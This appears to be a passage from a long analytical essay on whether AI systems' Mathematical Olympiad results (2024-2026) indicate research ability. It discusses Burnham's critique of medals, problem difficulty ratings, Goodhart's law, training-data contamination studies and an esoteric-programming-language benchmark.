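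The argument about years of reading implies a long delay between contest success and research, but the delay was short in at least one case. In May 2026, ten months after the gold medals, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

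### Waiting for a verdict

Litt's list of obstacles also included "unclear rewards". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires an automatic check of each attempt. Contest problems suit this well because a checker can quickly compare an answer with the known one or run a program on tests. A research project may take months to judge, and experts may still disagree about its value. The training that produced high contest scores might therefore not produce research ability, because research provides too little feedback.

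In mathematics, Lean removes part of the difficulty of checking a proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that an important proof usually takes months to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

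A program can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person must check that this statement is the real problem. Five days after the announcement, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* found that nobody outside the team had yet reported doing this check. Alpöge said he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

Judging a proof's importance takes longer still. Abouzaid said that mathematicians tend to value a result for the questions it raises, which may take years to appear. At a Stanford symposium, Tao proposed testing whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions (*Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). Neither test gives a model a quick reward. In the laboratory sciences, even correctness is slow to check, so the argument still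 mostly holds there.

### When a score becomes a target

A measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, because people who are judged by a number tend to work on improving that number. Economists call this Goodhart's law. AI companies had strong reasons to aim at the IMO, and Marcus and Davis pointed out that Google had used selected solutions and Olympiad tips. Neither company had explained why its system did so well, so Marcus and Davis saw little reason to assume that the techniques would work on other kinds of problem.

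OpenAI answered that its methods were general. In a second forum thread, Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), Jiang pointed out that a general method can still produce a specialist. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned by a general method but could only play Go. He said that if OpenAI's techniques extended easily to research mathematics, the company should start proving conjectures in the coming months. The unit distance result arguably meets this test, but it presumably came from a newer model, so it does not show that the 2025 techniques were responsible.

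A simple model illustrates how much targeting contests could weaken the link between scores and research ability. Suppose a contest score is the sum of two independent quantities, research ability and contest preparation. The correlation between score and research ability is then 1/√(1 + v), where v is the variance of preparation divided by the variance of ability. If all developers prepare their systems to a similar degree, v might be 0.25 and the correlation 0.89. If some prepare heavily and others hardly at all, v might be 4 and the correlation 0.45.

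Uneven preparation therefore distorts a ranking. If every developer prepared equally hard, the order would stay the same until scores reached the maximum, but each system would need less research ability to win gold than an unprepared one would. The delay between winning gold and doing novel research would then be longer, and anyone who expected the old delay would predict research ability too soon.

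This argument has limits. The IMO sets new problems every year, so a developer cannot prepare a system by giving it the answers, although practice on similar problems may help a great deal. Preparation might also build real ability, as it does in students. If so, preparation would not be independent of research ability, and the model above would exaggerate the harm.

Some mathematicians now apply the same argument to open problems. On this view, a count of solved open problems could become as poor a measure of research as a contest score. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis, a former mathematician, once announced what he considers his best theorem on a conference slide and never wrote up the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would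 do it, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. In October 2026 Tao told an audience at Caltech that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

### What later success can refute

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, thinks sceptics keep changing their standard for AI. Responding to mathematicians who expect that AI will not be good at building new theories, he told Understanding AI that people first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest mathematics but would never do research. One former doubter, a mathematician writing in The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, admitted that his assumption that language models were incapable of original mathematical thinking "has not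 aged well".

Tsimerman's reply is effective against forecasts. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that world-class AI mathematicians would exist within a year, and Marcus and Davis called this "pure fantasy". They observed that an AI system had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. Within a year, that was no longer true. Their dismissal was too confident, although a system that settles a famous problem may still lack much of what makes a world-class mathematician.

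The claim that contest scores are poor evidence about research is harder to refute. If a 2026 model can do research because its developers trained it differently, 2025 contest scores may have been poor evidence of that ability. Refuting the claim would take evidence that models with higher contest scores are also better at research, or that contest ability contributes to research ability, and not only that contest success came first.

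No number of correct proofs could refute the view that mathematics is about human understanding. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the AI-generated proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. Her objection concerns what mathematics is for, so someone who accepts it can still expect AI systems to solve every problem they are given.

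## The view that contests measure one part of research

A contest score adds up marks for different kinds of problems, so two systems can reach the same total with different skills. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, therefore treats a medal as weak evidence and the proofs behind it as much better evidence. In an essay that Epoch AI published before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), he explained what he would look for. That August, after OpenAI and Google announced their scores, he assessed the results in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

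Burnham thinks that some Olympiad problems call for abilities that would matter well beyond contests, but that a system can win gold without those abilities. Some developers also describe contest ability as only part of what research takes. In the Google DeepMind paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) wrote that professional research also requires navigating a vast literature and constructing much longer proofs.

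### Abstraction, creativity and depth

The easier IMO problems require little more than a careful proof and a good knowledge of the mathematics that contestants study. Burnham says the harder ones also demand abstraction (deriving general truths), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (taking many steps). The hardest problems take many steps, each involving a new abstraction.

AI systems can reach depth more easily than contestants, because a computer can work through hundreds of cases and a student with 90 minutes per problem cannot. Knowledge can also take the place of creativity. The trick that solves a problem may appear in an obscure journal article that no teenager has read but that is in a language model's training data. Models' answers to the third problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest in the same format as the IMO, linked it to a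 topic called Gabriel graphs. Burnham suspected that the organisers had expected no contestant to notice this link, though it was not enough for the models to solve the problem.

To judge difficulty, Burnham relied on Evan Chen, who coaches the American IMO team. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) rates problems from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, with well-trained students in mind. A 5 is barely hard enough for the IMO. At 25, members of the strongest teams may start to have trouble, and at 45 only a handful of contestants usually succeed. Chen calls 50 "brutal" and considers it the limit for a timed exam. The scale ends roughly where research begins, since a result from an undergraduate research programme with a 15-page proof might get 60, and Chen would not rate Fermat's Last Theorem at all.

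Chen insists that the ratings are his personal opinion. They reflect tedious detail as well as ideas, so a long routine calculation can get a high rating. He complained in his blog post *MOHS was a mistake* (vEnhance, 2024) that his students stopped thinking clearly when they argued about difficulty. Still, the ratings are useful for comparing one year's contest paper with another's.

| Problem | 2024 rating | AI system that solved it in 2024 | 2025 rating | OpenAI and Google in 2025 |
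|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | AlphaProof | 5 | both solved it |
| 2 | 25 | AlphaProof | 20 | both solved it |
| 3 | 45 | none | 25 | both solved it |
| 4 | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 | 15 | both solved it |
| 5 | 35 | none | 15 | both solved it |
| 6 | 40 | AlphaProof | 50 | neither solved it |

The 2025 systems solved one more problem than Google's had in 2024, but five of the 2025 problems had a difficulty rating of 25 or below from Chen. Among the contests Chen has rated, which go back to 2000, only 2001 had as many. A system that could solve every problem rated up to 25 and nothing harder would have solved between two and four problems in each contest from 2015 to 2024. Gold required five full solutions in seven of those ten years, so the system would usually have missed it, but it would have won gold in 2025.

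Real systems have no such neat threshold. In 2024 AlphaProof solved a problem whose difficulty Chen rated 40 but failed on one he rated 35. Its proof of the harder problem helps explain why.

### How AlphaProof solved Problem 6 in 2024

The problem gives one property of a function and asks for a proof that the function must have another. People solve it by building up general facts about the function, perhaps starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given property over and over until it had a long case-by-case analysis. Lean checked every step, so the proof was correct. The organisers' guide for markers contained seven solutions, and Burnham found that none of them looked like AlphaProof's.

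In his terms, AlphaProof had used depth as a substitute for abstraction. He suspected that most mathematicians would see this kind of grinding as a dead end for most interesting problems. Both problems that AlphaProof missed were in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging objects. Neither seemed solvable by grinding, because contestants made no progress until they understood some deeper structure.

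Burnham may underestimate what grinding can achieve. In 1976, mathematicians proved the four colour theorem, which had been open for over a century, by having a computer check more than a thousand cases. But people first had to work out which cases would be enough, and that required the kind of abstraction he found missing from AlphaProof's proof.

Grinding is also hard to distinguish from creativity, and Burnham has drawn two different lessons from AlphaGo, a Go program trained by reinforcement learning. On his personal blog, in *alphaproof and the imo*, he wrote that AlphaProof still couldn't do anything people would call creative. But he added that people had judged AlphaGo brilliantly creative, so AlphaProof might yet surprise everyone. In his pre-contest essay for Epoch AI, he wondered instead whether AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished professional players in 2016, owed more to brute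 force than anyone had realised. Unlike a Go move, a proof lets readers see how the system reached its result.

### What the 2025 proofs looked like

The easiest problem of 2025 may be the most revealing. In it, n lines must cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

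The edge of the triangle contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them. If n is 4 or more, 3n − 3 is greater than 2n, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle with n − 1 points along each side and n − 1 lines to cover it. The number of sunny lines has not changed. A solver can repeat this step to reduce every case to n = 3, then check that case directly.

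Chen's solution makes the reduction in one sentence, but Burnham's side-by-side comparison of the proofs shows that OpenAI's and Google's systems needed paragraphs of algebra for it. Burnham thinks language models lack the spatial intuition to see that the smaller triangle is the same problem, so they have to establish it with symbols. The publicly available models that tried Problem 1 all failed, although one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved Problem 3, which Chen rated 20 points harder. A rating based on students is evidently only a rough guide to how hard a problem will be for a model.

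Problem 3 concerns functions on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. Because the condition holds for all values, solvers can learn a lot by substituting particular ones. Setting both a and b equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. Trying prime numbers next shows that, unless f(n) always equals n, every value of f is a power of 2. A few more steps show that f(n) is never more than 4n, which is the bound the problem asks for. Both systems took this route with minor variations, and Burnham judged that it involves little more than doing the obvious thing.

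The result was still awkward for him, because before the contest he had given only a 5 percent chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or 6, or solve any problem in a notably creative way. He argues that this Problem 3 was unusually easy, and Chen's ratings support this, since the third problem had been rated as low as 25 only in 2001 and 2015. He had also said in advance that somebody would have to read the proofs before drawing conclusions.

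A critic who decides that a problem needed no creativity after a machine has solved it could say the same of every problem a machine solves. Burnham partly avoided this by naming a problem that he thought did need something like creativity, Problem 5 of 2024. The version of Google's Deep Think then on sale failed on it in all six of his attempts, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high failed in all 100. The problem is therefore a fixed test for later models, although its published solutions may be in their training data.

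Problem 6 was far harder than the rest. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The minimum is 2,112. The obvious approach, which leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills each side of it with 2,024 strips, takes 4,048. Proving that no arrangement uses fewer than 2,112 tiles is harder than finding one that uses that many. Burnham thought the problem required a great deal of abstraction, creativity and depth. No AI system seems to have found even the right number.

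### Why Burnham credited the systems with reliability

Burnham concluded that the gold medal showed greater reliability in writing proofs but gave no sign of a new capability. AI systems had already solved problems like the first five. In May 2025, Google had announced that Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30, higher than any of those five.

Publicly available models had also come fairly close on the IMO paper. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on contests too recent to be in their training data, found that they scored below 40 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in the best of its four attempts and got substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. A UCLA professor claimed that the same model reached a gold-level result without further training when he organised its attempts better, though nobody had independently verified this when Burnham wrote.

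OpenAI and Google each made only one submission, and neither left a logical gap in any of its five proofs. Google DeepMind reported that the IMO's president said graders found Google's proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Each system may have discarded weaker drafts first, so the result reflects the whole procedure and not necessarily a single attempt.

Reliability deserves more weight than the title of Burnham's essay suggests. If a model solves each of five problems half the time, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 3 percent chance of solving all five. If it solves each problem 95 percent of the time, the chance is 77 percent. Research needs the same improvement because errors accumulate over a long argument. Burnham thought the improvement might extend beyond mathematics to other fields where experts recognise good work but cannot write a test for it.

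He also left open whether the systems had new abilities. The paper contained no problem between 25 and 50 that could have revealed them.

### The stick-cutting problem of 2026

The third problem of the 2026 Olympiad was a better test. It is a hard combinatorics problem about two players and a stick of length 1. The first player, Liu Bang, marks up to n points on the stick, and then Xiang Yu marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. Contestants had to find the largest share that Liu can guarantee.

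The answer is 2^n/(2^(n+1) − 1), which is two thirds when n is 1. In *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, Chen (2026) describes a tempting approach that fails. Xiang repeatedly cuts the longest piece, either in half or so that one part matches the second-longest piece. Chen's counterexample is a stick in five pieces, for which no sequence of these cuts works.

A successful idea is to compare whole groups of pieces. Liu's n marks create n + 1 pieces, which can form 2^(n+1) different groups, counting the empty one. Each group's total length lies between 0 and 1, so two of the totals differ by at most 1/(2^(n+1) − 1). Xiang lines up those two groups and cuts each to match the other, then halves every piece that belongs to neither. Nearly all the pieces now come in equal pairs, which the players split evenly, so Liu's lead is at most the difference between the two totals. Liu can secure a lead of exactly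 1/(2^(n+1) − 1) by marking the stick so that its pieces have lengths in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on.

The last principle in Xiang's strategy, that two of many totals in a small range must be close together, is standard contest material. The idea of considering groups is less obvious. Abstraction also helps in the other half of the proof, which shows that Liu's division works. Chen notes that one simple argument succeeds only if the solver proves a more general claim about every possible division, not just Liu's.

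People found the problem very hard. The median contestant scored zero on it, and only two of the six Americans, whose team came second, got full marks, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*.

Several AI systems solved the stick problem. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four separate solutions to each of the six problems without tools. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had selected in advance, and gave all six full marks. The human marks are the stronger evidence, because Anthropic ran the test and two of the three models on the panel were its own. If the panel was right, Opus 5 solved the stick problem in all four attempts.

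*deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, a blog post by the AI coding tool company Cline, compared eight models on the same paper. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 got full marks on the stick problem, and Claude Fable 5 got six out of seven. The other five models got three or less, although four of them had perfect scores on Problems 1, 4 and 5.

Three of those models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro, still scored 30 marks each, one more than the cutoff for gold. Each solved only three problems completely and earned the rest of its marks from partial credit. This strongly supports Burnham's view of medals. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached gold level, but it solved the hardest combinatorics problem, which DeepSeek V4 Flash did not come close to solving.

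The marks do not show how the successful models found their solutions. A model might have thought of comparing groups, recalled a similar argument from training, or found a longer route that no person would choose. Cline published the solutions, so mathematicians can read them the way Burnham read the 2025 proofs. Until they do, the result shows that some models can solve a problem on which an obvious step-by-step method fails, but it is weaker evidence that they can invent a method.

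Problem 6 of the 2026 Olympiad concerns a sequence of whole numbers. Chen reports that some of the coordinators tried to prove a more general statement, which ignored the order of the numbers and turned out to be false. They were asking why the theorem holds and how far it extends, as researchers do. Contestants did not have to ask these questions, so a perfect Olympiad score does not show whether an AI system would think to ask them.

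According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Burnham argued in May 2026 that developers of new tests would have to give up at least one of four familiar features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who outperform the AI. Olympiad problems are short and can be set in text, but few experts still outperform the best models on them.

### When failure tells more than success

If contests measure one necessary part of research, failing should count heavily against a system and passing should count only a little in its favour. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of 100 AI systems can do research, and that 19 of those 20 win gold, as do 40 of the other 80. A system that wins gold then has about a 32 percent chance of being able to do research, up from 20 percent, while one that doesn't win has about a 2 percent chance.

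Of the 59 systems that won gold, 19 can do research, so learning only that a system won gold raises the chance that it can do research from 20 to 32 percent. Only one of the 41 systems that failed can do research, so learning of a failure lowers the chance to about 2 percent.

The table adds two more invented cases. In the second row, developers have trained nearly all their systems for the contest. In the third, the test is a single problem that requires a new idea. The chance before the test is 20 percent in every row.

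| Test | Research-capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance of research ability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Gold medal after widespread contest training | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| One problem that needs a new idea | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

Once almost every system wins gold, a gold medal barely changes the estimate of a system's research ability. A single hard problem works the opposite way, because solving it is strong evidence of that ability and failing to solve it is weak evidence against it. This is a good reason to look at individual problems, provided somebody can tell which ones need a new idea.

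The first row also depends on the assumption that systems capable of research nearly always do well in contests, which may be false. Google's AlphaEvolve improved on known results for some research-level mathematical problems by writing programs that search for better numerical solutions. It did this without writing Olympiad-style proofs. Failing a contest would be weak evidence that such a system can't do research, so the table's example applies mainly to research that depends on proofs.

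### Where the three positions disagree

People could accept the medal scores described so far whether they see contest success as a signal of research ability, think it has little bearing on research, or share Burnham's view. These three groups would make different predictions on six other points.

- Training-data coverage is how densely a model's training data contains problems and methods like the one it is asked to solve. If contest scores depend mostly on dense coverage, they will exaggerate what a system can do on unfamiliar questions, as the sceptics expect.
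- Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. If contest training improves research, the signal is stronger than a mere correlation. Burnham's view would fit a narrower benefit, such as better proofs without better questions.
- Contest scores may or may not agree with scores on research benchmarks, whose questions already have known answers. Close agreement among systems of the same age would support using contests to rank them.
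- The record on open problems shows whether strong contest systems go on to produce new results, and how often they fail when they try.
- Solutions to open problems may contain new ideas or only known methods applied with great patience. A long list of the second kind would establish that AI systems can do useful research, while leaving Burnham's doubt about creativity in place.
- Reach beyond mathematics is where the positions differ most. Proof writing matters little in much of computing and the laboratory sciences, so even a perfect guide to mathematical research could be a poor guide to research there.

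## How much of contest success comes from training data

A model's training data can help it solve a contest problem by containing the problem itself, a close copy of it, or only other problems that can be solved with the same techniques. Researchers call the first two cases contamination. The third is training-data coverage without contamination, and well-prepared students have the same advantage.

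One newly written problem from *AMO-Bench* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate all three. The task is to find the smallest possible total of 2,024 positive numbers x₁, x₂, …, x₂₀₂₄ that satisfy xₖ + xₘ ≥ km whenever k is less than m. A solver can pair x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄ and so on. Adding the conditions for these 1,012 pairs shows that the total is at least 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 + … + 2,023 × 2,024, which is 1,382,935,444. Setting xₖ = k²/2 − 1/4 satisfies every condition and gives exactly this total, so it is the minimum.

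A model that has seen the problem can recall the ten-digit answer. If it has seen a version with 100 numbers, it mostly has to redo the arithmetic. If it has seen neither, it may still know from many other problems that adding up paired conditions often gives a useful bound. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### Exact copies

When training data are public, a program can easily find exact copies of test problems by searching for long runs of words that appear in both. Most companies keep their data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in a model's output. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

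The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size from Meta. MATH-500 is a sample of the MATH problems in Wei's list. The AMC is an American contest that is easier than the AIME, and LiveMathBench is a collection of problems released in May 2025.

| Problem set | Endings Qwen reproduced exactly | Endings Llama reproduced exactly |
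|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's training data almost certainly contained many of the older problems. Qwen gave the right final answer to 53.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when shown only part of each question.

Testing whether a model can complete a partly shown problem can miss memorization or wrongly suggest it. A model may remember a solution but not the wording of the question, and some endings are easy to guess. When shown 80 percent of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed 17 percent of the problems exactly and Llama 10 percent, although neither model is likely to have seen them before.

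Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, but Llama gained little or got worse with the same kind of rewards. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Qwen improved steadily on these problems only when the rewards were correct.

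Their explanation depends on a detail of the training algorithm, which discourages any single update from changing a word's probability by more than 20 percent of its current value. When the rewards are random, this limit tends to lower a probability that has risen too far and raise one that has fallen too far. If a model already gives a memorised word a probability of 85 percent, the upper limit is 102 percent, which no probability can reach. The limit can then only raise the probability, so random rewards strengthen what the model has memorised. A gain on an old contest set may therefore have little to do with better reasoning.

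Alibaba's later Qwen3 models showed similar signs of memorization. Leading models now score near the maximum even on recent contests of this kind. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena project's tests, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97 percent on the February 2026 AIME. But OpenAI released that model in April, so its training data could have included the problems.

### Close copies

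A search for matching words often misses a copy of a problem if the story or the numbers have been changed. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the data used to train Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They counted a text as a copy if it posed the same task as a test problem, posed a more general version of that task, or gave the idea needed to solve the problem.

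The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the much larger body of text from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and found the texts closest to each test problem. A language model then judged which of those were copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues found copies of 76 percent of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, the programming contest site. Easier problems were more likely to have copies. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the copies, and the filter Anthropic has described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed less than 1 percent. The training data of newer models therefore probably contains close copies, though only their developers could check.

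The researchers consider 76 percent a lower bound, because the judge missed some copies and the search was incomplete. But the figure could be too high. A problem counts toward it if the judge flags any of the problem's 100 closest texts, so rare mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1 percent of texts, independently, 63 percent of problems would have at least one false copy. The first judge's error rate on pairs labelled by hand was as high as 5.5 percent, which is why a second model rechecked the pairs it had flagged. Counting only the closest text gives 28 percent, and false flags affect that figure much less.

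Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in a test and then tested it on all of them. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the copied half and the unseen half. When copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts about similar subjects that were not copies made almost no difference.

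The gains mostly did not extend to related tests. For example, accuracy on a set of detective puzzles stayed flat, although the model was close to guessing on them from the start, so they may have been too hard to show a benefit.

This weakens the defence that the IMO sets new problems every year, because the new problems resemble earlier ones much as one half of a test resembles the other. Training on old problems could raise scores on new ones without improving much else. The size of this effect in contests is unknown, because the experiment did not include Olympiad problems or training on the Codeforces copies.

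### Fresh papers and little-known contests

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the March 2025 USAMO, the American national Olympiad, within hours of the problems' release. The best model released before the contest scored just under 5 percent, or about 2 marks out of 42. Models were already doing well on the AIME. Their success there may have come from memory, but the USAMO is also harder than the AIME and requires full proofs, and either difference could explain the lower score.

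*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 percent on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 percent. A panel of language models marked the solutions first, and people then reviewed all of them. The review was useful because Claude Opus 4.6 had given its own solutions 59 percent, while their final mark was 47 percent. GPT-5.4's score is less likely to reflect training on the contest problems, because the model came out on 5 March, the month of the contest, while GPT-5.5 came out in April.

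Copying cannot plausibly explain a rise from 5 to 95 percent on new problems. Some of the rise might come from new problems that closely resemble old ones or use the same techniques, but every developer had access to the old Olympiad papers in both years. Even so, the models that MathArena tested in 2026 scored from 45 to 98 percent. Much of that difference must come from something besides public contest problems, such as better training methods, more computation or private data.

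Another new paper supports the same conclusion. The organisers of the Putnam Competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, officially marked AI solutions to the December 2025 problems. A system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86 percent, which would have put it among the top three human contestants.

Little-known contests offer a different check, because fewer websites discuss their problems and models are less likely to have seen them in training. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (Golladay and Bani Yaghoub, 2025) tested three models on 30 problems from the Missouri Collegiate Mathematics Competition. GPT-4o-mini solved 23 percent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 60 percent and DeepSeek-V3 83 percent. The margins of error are wide with so few problems, and DeepSeek-V3's true rate could be anywhere from 69 to 97 percent.

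This study provides little evidence about coverage. The contest's archive is online, and its setters take some problems from the Putnam and from Soviet Olympiads, so copies of the problems may be common. The study also didn't test the models on a well-known contest of equal difficulty for comparison. All three models are far behind current systems. The DeepSeek system's score of 86 percent on the Putnam gives some idea of how a newer system would do.

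AMO-Bench is a better test of how models do on problems that have no copies in their training data, since experts wrote all 50 problems for it. An and colleagues compared each problem with existing data sets, searched the web for similar ones, and asked the reviewers whether they had seen anything like it. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored highest of 26 models, averaging 52.4 percent over 32 attempts. Leading models were then scoring above 90 percent on the AIME.

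The difference of about 40 points does not measure contamination. An and colleagues required every problem to be at least as hard as an IMO problem, and kept only those that at least two advanced models had each failed in all three attempts. Models will do badly on problems chosen this way even if memorization did not raise their other scores. The best models also solved more than 70 percent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), so their low scores were partly due to inconsistency.

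The October scores are probably out of date as well. MathArena built a similar set, Apex, from 12 contest problems that every model it tested in August 2025 had failed to solve. By May 2026 the best score on it was 80 percent. The Apex problems were public throughout that time, so some of the increase could come from contamination.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Even new problems can require techniques that models have seen in training. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tried to directly reduce how much the training data covered the task by keeping the problems the same and changing the programming language. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to standard algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. The models received full documentation for each language.

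The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model scored above 11.2 percent, and nearly every problem the models solved was from the easiest of four levels. Three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

One objection is that the languages themselves are harder. Brainfuck has eight commands, which do little more than move along a row of cells and add or subtract one. To add two numbers, a program has to repeatedly subtract one from the first cell and add one to the second until the first reaches zero. Any Python program has an equivalent in Brainfuck, but a good Python programmer would also struggle to write it.

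Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not bring leading models' scores close to zero. They note that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, found new algorithms, and do well in Rust, a mainstream language with less published code than Python. The IMO comparison does not answer the objection, which is that Brainfuck makes simple tasks hard. Rust is a better comparison, but its designers meant it to be practical, whereas Brainfuck is deliberately awkward. Sharma and Chopra themselves say the strange syntax is a more important source of difficulty than the shortage of training data.

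Their own figures can be used to check how closely scores follow a language's scarcity. They estimated how common each language is by counting the projects labelled with its name on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Python's label appears on 684,596 projects.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
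| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.1, so scarcity hardly predicts the scores among these languages. Five languages are too few for a firm conclusion, but if scarcity were the main cause, scores in Whitespace should not have been lower than in a language with 11 projects.

One failure, in the programming language Whitespace, does suggest that habits from training matter. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Even when explicitly told to write nothing else, the models added visible characters, such as an English introduction. They kept to a familiar format, so they failed regardless of how hard the problem was.

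A limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have lowered the scores. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. GPT-5 used an average of about 37,000 tokens per problem on AMO-Bench, so the limit may have cut some attempts short if it covered the models' reasoning as well as their code.

Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show that scarce training data causes the gap. A researcher would need to invent languages with equally complex syntax, train models on different amounts of each, and compare the results.

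The EsoLang-Bench website reports that coding agents, which can run a program and correct it, were about twice as accurate as models without that help, though the highest score in any one language was still only 13.8 percent. But on a blog about coding tools, Vaughan (2026) describes a June 2026 follow-up in which six coding agents attempted the problems in four of the languages. The best agent scored 88.4 percentage points higher than the worst, so it must have scored at least 88.4 percent.

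Vaughan's *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Escape Unfamiliar Languages* (2026) reports that the strongest agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mostly wrote Python programs to generate code in the rare languages instead of writing it themselves. GPT-5.4 had also been in the first study, where it never scored above 11.2 percent. It had not learned the rare languages since then, but with tools it could turn an unfamiliar task into one that its training covered well.

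### Whether research needs more than known methods

Mathematicians do something similar when they translate a problem into a field with better tools, as Frey and Ribet did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles still had to find a new technique to prove it. Dependence on known material is therefore a serious obstacle in some research, though not an obstacle in all of it.

In an interview after the 2025 Olympiad, Terence Tao told IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that AI "really struggles" outside the literature and its training data. He was talking about that year's systems. If he was right, contests overstate AI's ability, because solutions to contest problems have been published for decades.

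However, researchers also recombine known methods, and a model trained on a wide range of papers may be unusually good at this. A specialist may know the techniques of two or three fields well. Lior Horesh, a researcher at IBM, said in the same article that the connections within existing mathematics are more than any person can grasp. If the right method for a problem in one field was already published in another field's journals, broad coverage is an advantage, and it seems odd to count that against a system that finds the method.

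This reply works for research that produces new results with existing methods. Tao himself expected AI to help with what he called the long tail, the hundreds of thousands of problems that mathematicians rarely get to. Many of these need no deep creativity. Sometimes the answer is already in the literature, as it was for eight of the 13 Erdős problems that a Gemini-based agent dealt with in a study cited by Sharma and Chopra.

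The reply does not answer Buzzard's point about problems for which experts can see that the known methods are too weak. It also applies only weakly to young fields, which have little to recombine, and to laboratory work that depends on skills and failed experiments that nobody wrote up. It does not cover the invention of new theories either, although people who invent them also start from what they have read.

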